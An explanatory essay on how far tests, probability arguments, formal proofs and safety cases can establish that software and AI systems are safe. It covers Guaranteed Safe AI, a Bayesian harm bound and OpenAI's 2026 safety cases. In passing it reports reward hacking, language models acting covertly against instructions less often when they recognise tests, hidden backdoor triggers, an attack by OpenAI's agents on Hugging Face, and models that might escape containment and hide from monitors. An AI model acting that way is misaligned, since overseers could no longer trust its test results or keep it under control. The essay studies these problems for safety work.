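In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet* lists another from the announcement, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had reached the faulty line five million times without catching the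 problem. If those runs had been random draws from ordinary use, the 3/n bound would have been 6 × 10⁻⁷ per run, but a bound that low does not protect against an attacker who can work out which input triggers the flaw.

These are the developer's own figures, and Anthropic chose its examples to show how severe the flaws were, so they don't measure what share of old programs have such flaws. But they suggest that decades of earlier searching was less likely to find such flaws than people assumed.

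An optimiser can find bad inputs without anybody intending harm. Suppose a program scores plans, and one plan in a million gets a very high score only because of a fault in the scoring. Someone who picks a plan at random will almost never hit the fault. If a second program scores ten million random plans and picks the one with the highest score, there is about a 99.995 per cent chance that they include at least one such plan, and the program will then probably pick one. In a version of this problem that AI developers call reward hacking, a model in training gets a high reward by completing a task in a way its developers didn't intend.

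### Software that recognises a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have passed any number of further laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

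Suppose an assessor starts with a credence of 0.9 that a system is safe, 0.09 that it has an ordinary fault and 0.01 that it behaves badly only when it is not under test. A very long series of clean tests practically rules out an ordinary fault. By Bayes's rule, the credence that the system is safe rises to 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989, and stays there however many more clean tests follow. The credence that it behaves badly only when it is not under test rises slightly, from 0.01 to about 0.011.

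An AI system can behave this way without being programmed to. In 2025 Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, reported with OpenAI that language models covertly acted against their instructions less often when they recognised they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this recognition caused part of the difference. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work.

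Tests can also miss failures for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared when its staff used a long-running model.

### A mistake in the argument

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

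P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Neither term can be negative, so P(X) is at least P(X | not A) P(not A). A smaller estimate in the report would not lower this floor. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The floor is then one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's estimate. The tiny chance that Goldbach's conjecture fails, as estimated from the random model of the primes, had the same kind of floor.

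Extra doubt raises this probability because the report's estimate is so close to 0 that almost any alternative is larger. Usually, extra doubt makes a probability less certain without raising it.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

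Physics has similar cases. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because their model of the device left out a reaction involving lithium-7, even though the stakes were high and they understood the general theory.

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, physicists argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

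After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction.

After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original figure. A flaw in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false, so P(X | not A) should be the probability we would have given X without the argument. This is very hard to estimate for something like a new kind of matter, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have little idea what number to use.

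A smaller estimate of a risk doesn't remove the chance that the estimate is mistaken. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole. If there were even a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that this estimate was mistaken, and a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of disaster if it was, that possibility alone would contribute 10⁻²⁰ to the probability of disaster, at least 10²⁰ times his estimate.

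A second argument can lower the risk left by possible errors in the first if it doesn't share the first's weaknesses. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider is safe. Any black holes it produced should decay almost at once. If they didn't, present physics implies that they would keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that the Earth stopped. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These arguments share some physics, so we can't simply multiply their chances of failing.

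### When a credence of 0.999 is enough

As an invented example, suppose we are 99.9 per cent sure that a program will cause no failure during its job. We gain G if it works and lose L if it fails. The expected gain is 0.999 G and the expected loss is 0.001 L, so running the program is worthwhile on average as long as L is less than 999 times G.

| Use of the program | Gain if it works | Loss if it fails | Expected gain | Expected loss |
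|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a photo collection | £20 | £500 | £19.98 | 50p |
| Scheduling a factory for a year | £1 million | £50 million | £999,000 | £50,000 |
| Controlling a chemical plant for a year | £1 million | £5 billion | £999,000 | £5 million |

The credence is the same in every row, but only the first two uses are worth the risk. A further check might still make the program worth using in the chemical plant. Suppose the check costs £200,000 and would detect a dangerous fault nine times out of ten. If the program passes, the chance of failure falls to about one in 10,000 and the expected loss to about £500,000. The owner should pay for the check, because the plan has an expected profit of about £300,000 even after the cost of the check.

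A rule that accepts a program at a probability of 0.999 may be too weak when applied to many programs. If 1,000 programs each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them fails.

Ord and colleagues apply the calculation to colliders, using a world population of 6.5 billion. A 0.001 chance of destroying the Earth would be at least as bad as 6.5 million certain deaths. Even someone willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths would need a credence in safety of about 0.99999985. If the safety argument had a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

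One objection to giving so much weight to small chances of enormous losses is that we could never do anything, since we can't rule out that even dropping a pencil will somehow end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection to worrying about AI and replies that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. It adds that rough expert judgements are often the only probabilities available, and that doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

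### Proving one program safe

Some writers think mathematics rules out proofs that an AI is safe. *The Verification Gap* cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on halting. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a particular behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

This rules out a method that classifies every program correctly, but an engineer doesn't need one. The engineer can write a program and its proof together, and refuse to run any program without a proof. The engineer will refuse some safe programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

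Suppose a hospital has a planning program so complicated that nobody can predict what it will do, or even whether it will finish. The hospital connects it to a drug pump through this short program, which starts with none of the drug in the patient's blood.

```
once every hour:
    ask the planner for a dose, and wait at most one second
    if there is no answer: dose = 0
    if dose < 0: dose = 0
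    if dose > 5: dose = 5
    deliver the dose
```

Whatever the planner does, the pump delivers at most 5 units of the drug an hour. If the patient's body removes at least half of the drug each hour, we can also prove that the blood never contains more than 10 units, without deciding whether the planner halts. Suppose the blood contains at most 10 units just after one dose. An hour later at most 5 are left, and the next dose adds at most 5, so it again contains at most 10. The starting amount is 0, so the limit always holds.

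Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only of statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms. Some people wrongly infer from it that every safe program has a proof of its safety, but it doesn't guarantee one for programs like the earlier search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. Engineers can usually avoid such programs because they choose what to build.

### What the proof leaves out

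The proof about the pump depends on several assumptions. Damaged kidneys might remove only a quarter of the drug each hour, and the level could then approach 20 units. A limit of 10 might be too high for a child. The planner might also find a way to bypass the short program and control the pump directly. None of these would mean the proof was wrong, because it shows only that the stated property holds under its assumptions.

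*Probing the Improbable* mentions a bug that remained in Java's standard libraries for nine years. It was in the code for binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains. To find the middle, the program added the first and last positions of that part and halved the sum. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but a computer's whole numbers have a maximum, and in lists of more than about a billion items the sum could exceed it. The programmer Jon Bentley had published a proof that his version of binary search was correct, but the proof treated the numbers as if they had no maximum, and his version had the same bug.

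In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that let several computers share work or data. The systems' designers had used computer-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 faults, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

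In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults, none of them in the protocols that the designers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer, three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. The researchers then built a testing tool aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults automatically.

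In Ord and colleagues' formula, a proof makes P(X | A) equal to 0, and all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that an assumption is wrong. This is often a great improvement, because testers can concentrate on a few assumptions instead of every possible input. The size of the improvement depends on how easily they can check those assumptions.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to do for AI systems what the short program did for the pump. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, like the assumption about how fast the body removes a drug. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, like the limit of 10 units. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that model, and others can check the certificate.

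Dalrymple and colleagues allow the certificate to be either a proof of perfect safety or a sound upper limit on the probability of harm. If neither is possible, they would accept an estimate of such a limit that becomes correct with more computation.

They argue that tests alone can't give this assurance for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger in a model so that testers couldn't find it without breaking strong cryptography.

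Even an apparently simple inference from tests needs care. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. If we begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the probability that the rate is that low is only about 63 per cent. And if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn, the record no longer reflects the conditions in which the cars drive.

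Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that this approach only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people worked directly on the threats that worry them. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that we should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. A co-author of the 2024 paper answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

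Moving the problem can help a great deal. Doctors can measure how quickly a patient's body removes a drug, even if nobody can analyse the planner. But this works because the pump affects the patient in one simple way. An AI system that can write software and talk to people affects the world in far more ways, and nobody has a model of them all that we could trust as much as the doctors' measurement. For such systems, Hatfield-Dodds's objection seems right, at least for now.

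Safeguarded AI, a programme David Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put the idea into practice, and it has become narrower. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that he cancelled the next phase of the programme's machine-learning work because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the skills he needed. The programme now concentrates on tools for writing and checking proofs, and its first demonstration will probably be a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. In 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and the new director, Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme's focus as tools and cybersecurity.

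A firewall is much better suited to proof than a general-purpose AI system, because its designers can say precisely which messages it should let through. Dalrymple also expects it to be harder for AI systems to cheat when they have to prove code correct in all cases than when they only have to pass tests.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), accept that nobody knows which world model is right. They consider many possible models and calculate an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A separate program could then block any action whose limit is too high.

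Suppose three theories remain after the evidence so far.

| Theory | Credence | Chance of harm from the action | Credence × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The average chance of harm is about 0.7 per cent, and under the most credible theory it is far lower. Bengio and colleagues' cautious rule uses the chance of harm under the theory with the largest product in the last column. That is theory 3, so the limit is 50 per cent and the program should block the action.

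The rule works if the true theory has the highest credence. Theory 3's product is at least as large as the true theory's, but its credence is no larger, so its chance of harm must be at least as high as the true chance. With enough independent observations, the true theory will have the highest credence, provided it was on the list.

Observations of a changing world are not independent, so the true theory may never become the most probable. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the credence in the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, the credence has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.0005. A cautious program could consider every theory with a credence at or above that level and act as if the worst of them were true.

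As with any use of Bayes's rule, the true theory needs a positive prior. If that prior is extremely small, the program has to account for a huge number of theories that predict harm, and it may block almost everything. Somebody also has to define harm, and calculating the credences exactly is impossible for any rich set of theories. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build such a system, which he calls Scientist AI.

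### Outputs too rare to sample

If a model gives a dangerous output on one in a billion inputs, a tester who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see none. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC, where researchers also developed the presumption of independence, look for ways to estimate such probabilities with far fewer trials.

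"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" studies how often very small language models choose a particular next word. The researchers ran the models on more than four billion random inputs to find words with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well various methods could estimate these probabilities from about 65,000 runs.

One group of methods, called importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output. If a tester draws such an input 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, each occurrence is weighted by 1/1,000. The other group examines the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare output without producing it. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

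This could give an assessor a tail probability based on the model itself instead of a guess. But importance sampling underestimates the probability if it misses a class of bad inputs, such as those with a hidden trigger. Extrapolation doesn't need an example of a bad input, but it assumes extreme cases follow the pattern of ordinary ones. Both methods also start from a stated distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't follow it. The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025, and ARC has continued to look for methods that work from a model's internal structure.

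### OpenAI's safety cases

Aviation and nuclear engineers often combine several kinds of evidence, such as tests, proofs and expert judgement, in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument should show a critic which claims depend on which evidence.

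On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

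The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover a model's use after training. OpenAI recommends, among other things, records that a model can't alter and a monitor that automatically pauses a run when it detects dangerous behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought that full implementation would be a great improvement but didn't know whether it would be enough.

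By November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it had introduced safety cases, trained its frontier models without live internet access and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps followed an attack in July by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded from the attack that it shouldn't rely on containment alone. It uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails another may prevent harm.

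Like separately written versions of a program, these layers may not fail independently. A model capable enough to escape its container may also be better at hiding from the monitor. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment system to look for gaps. This is a better test than random use, but a later model may find gaps they missed.

Four outside organisations, including Apollo Research, are now examining some of the claims under agreements signed with OpenAI on 16 November. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last question matters most if a model can recognise a test, because clean results on the others may then mean little. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the same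 commentator, thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a further proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model, a task OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
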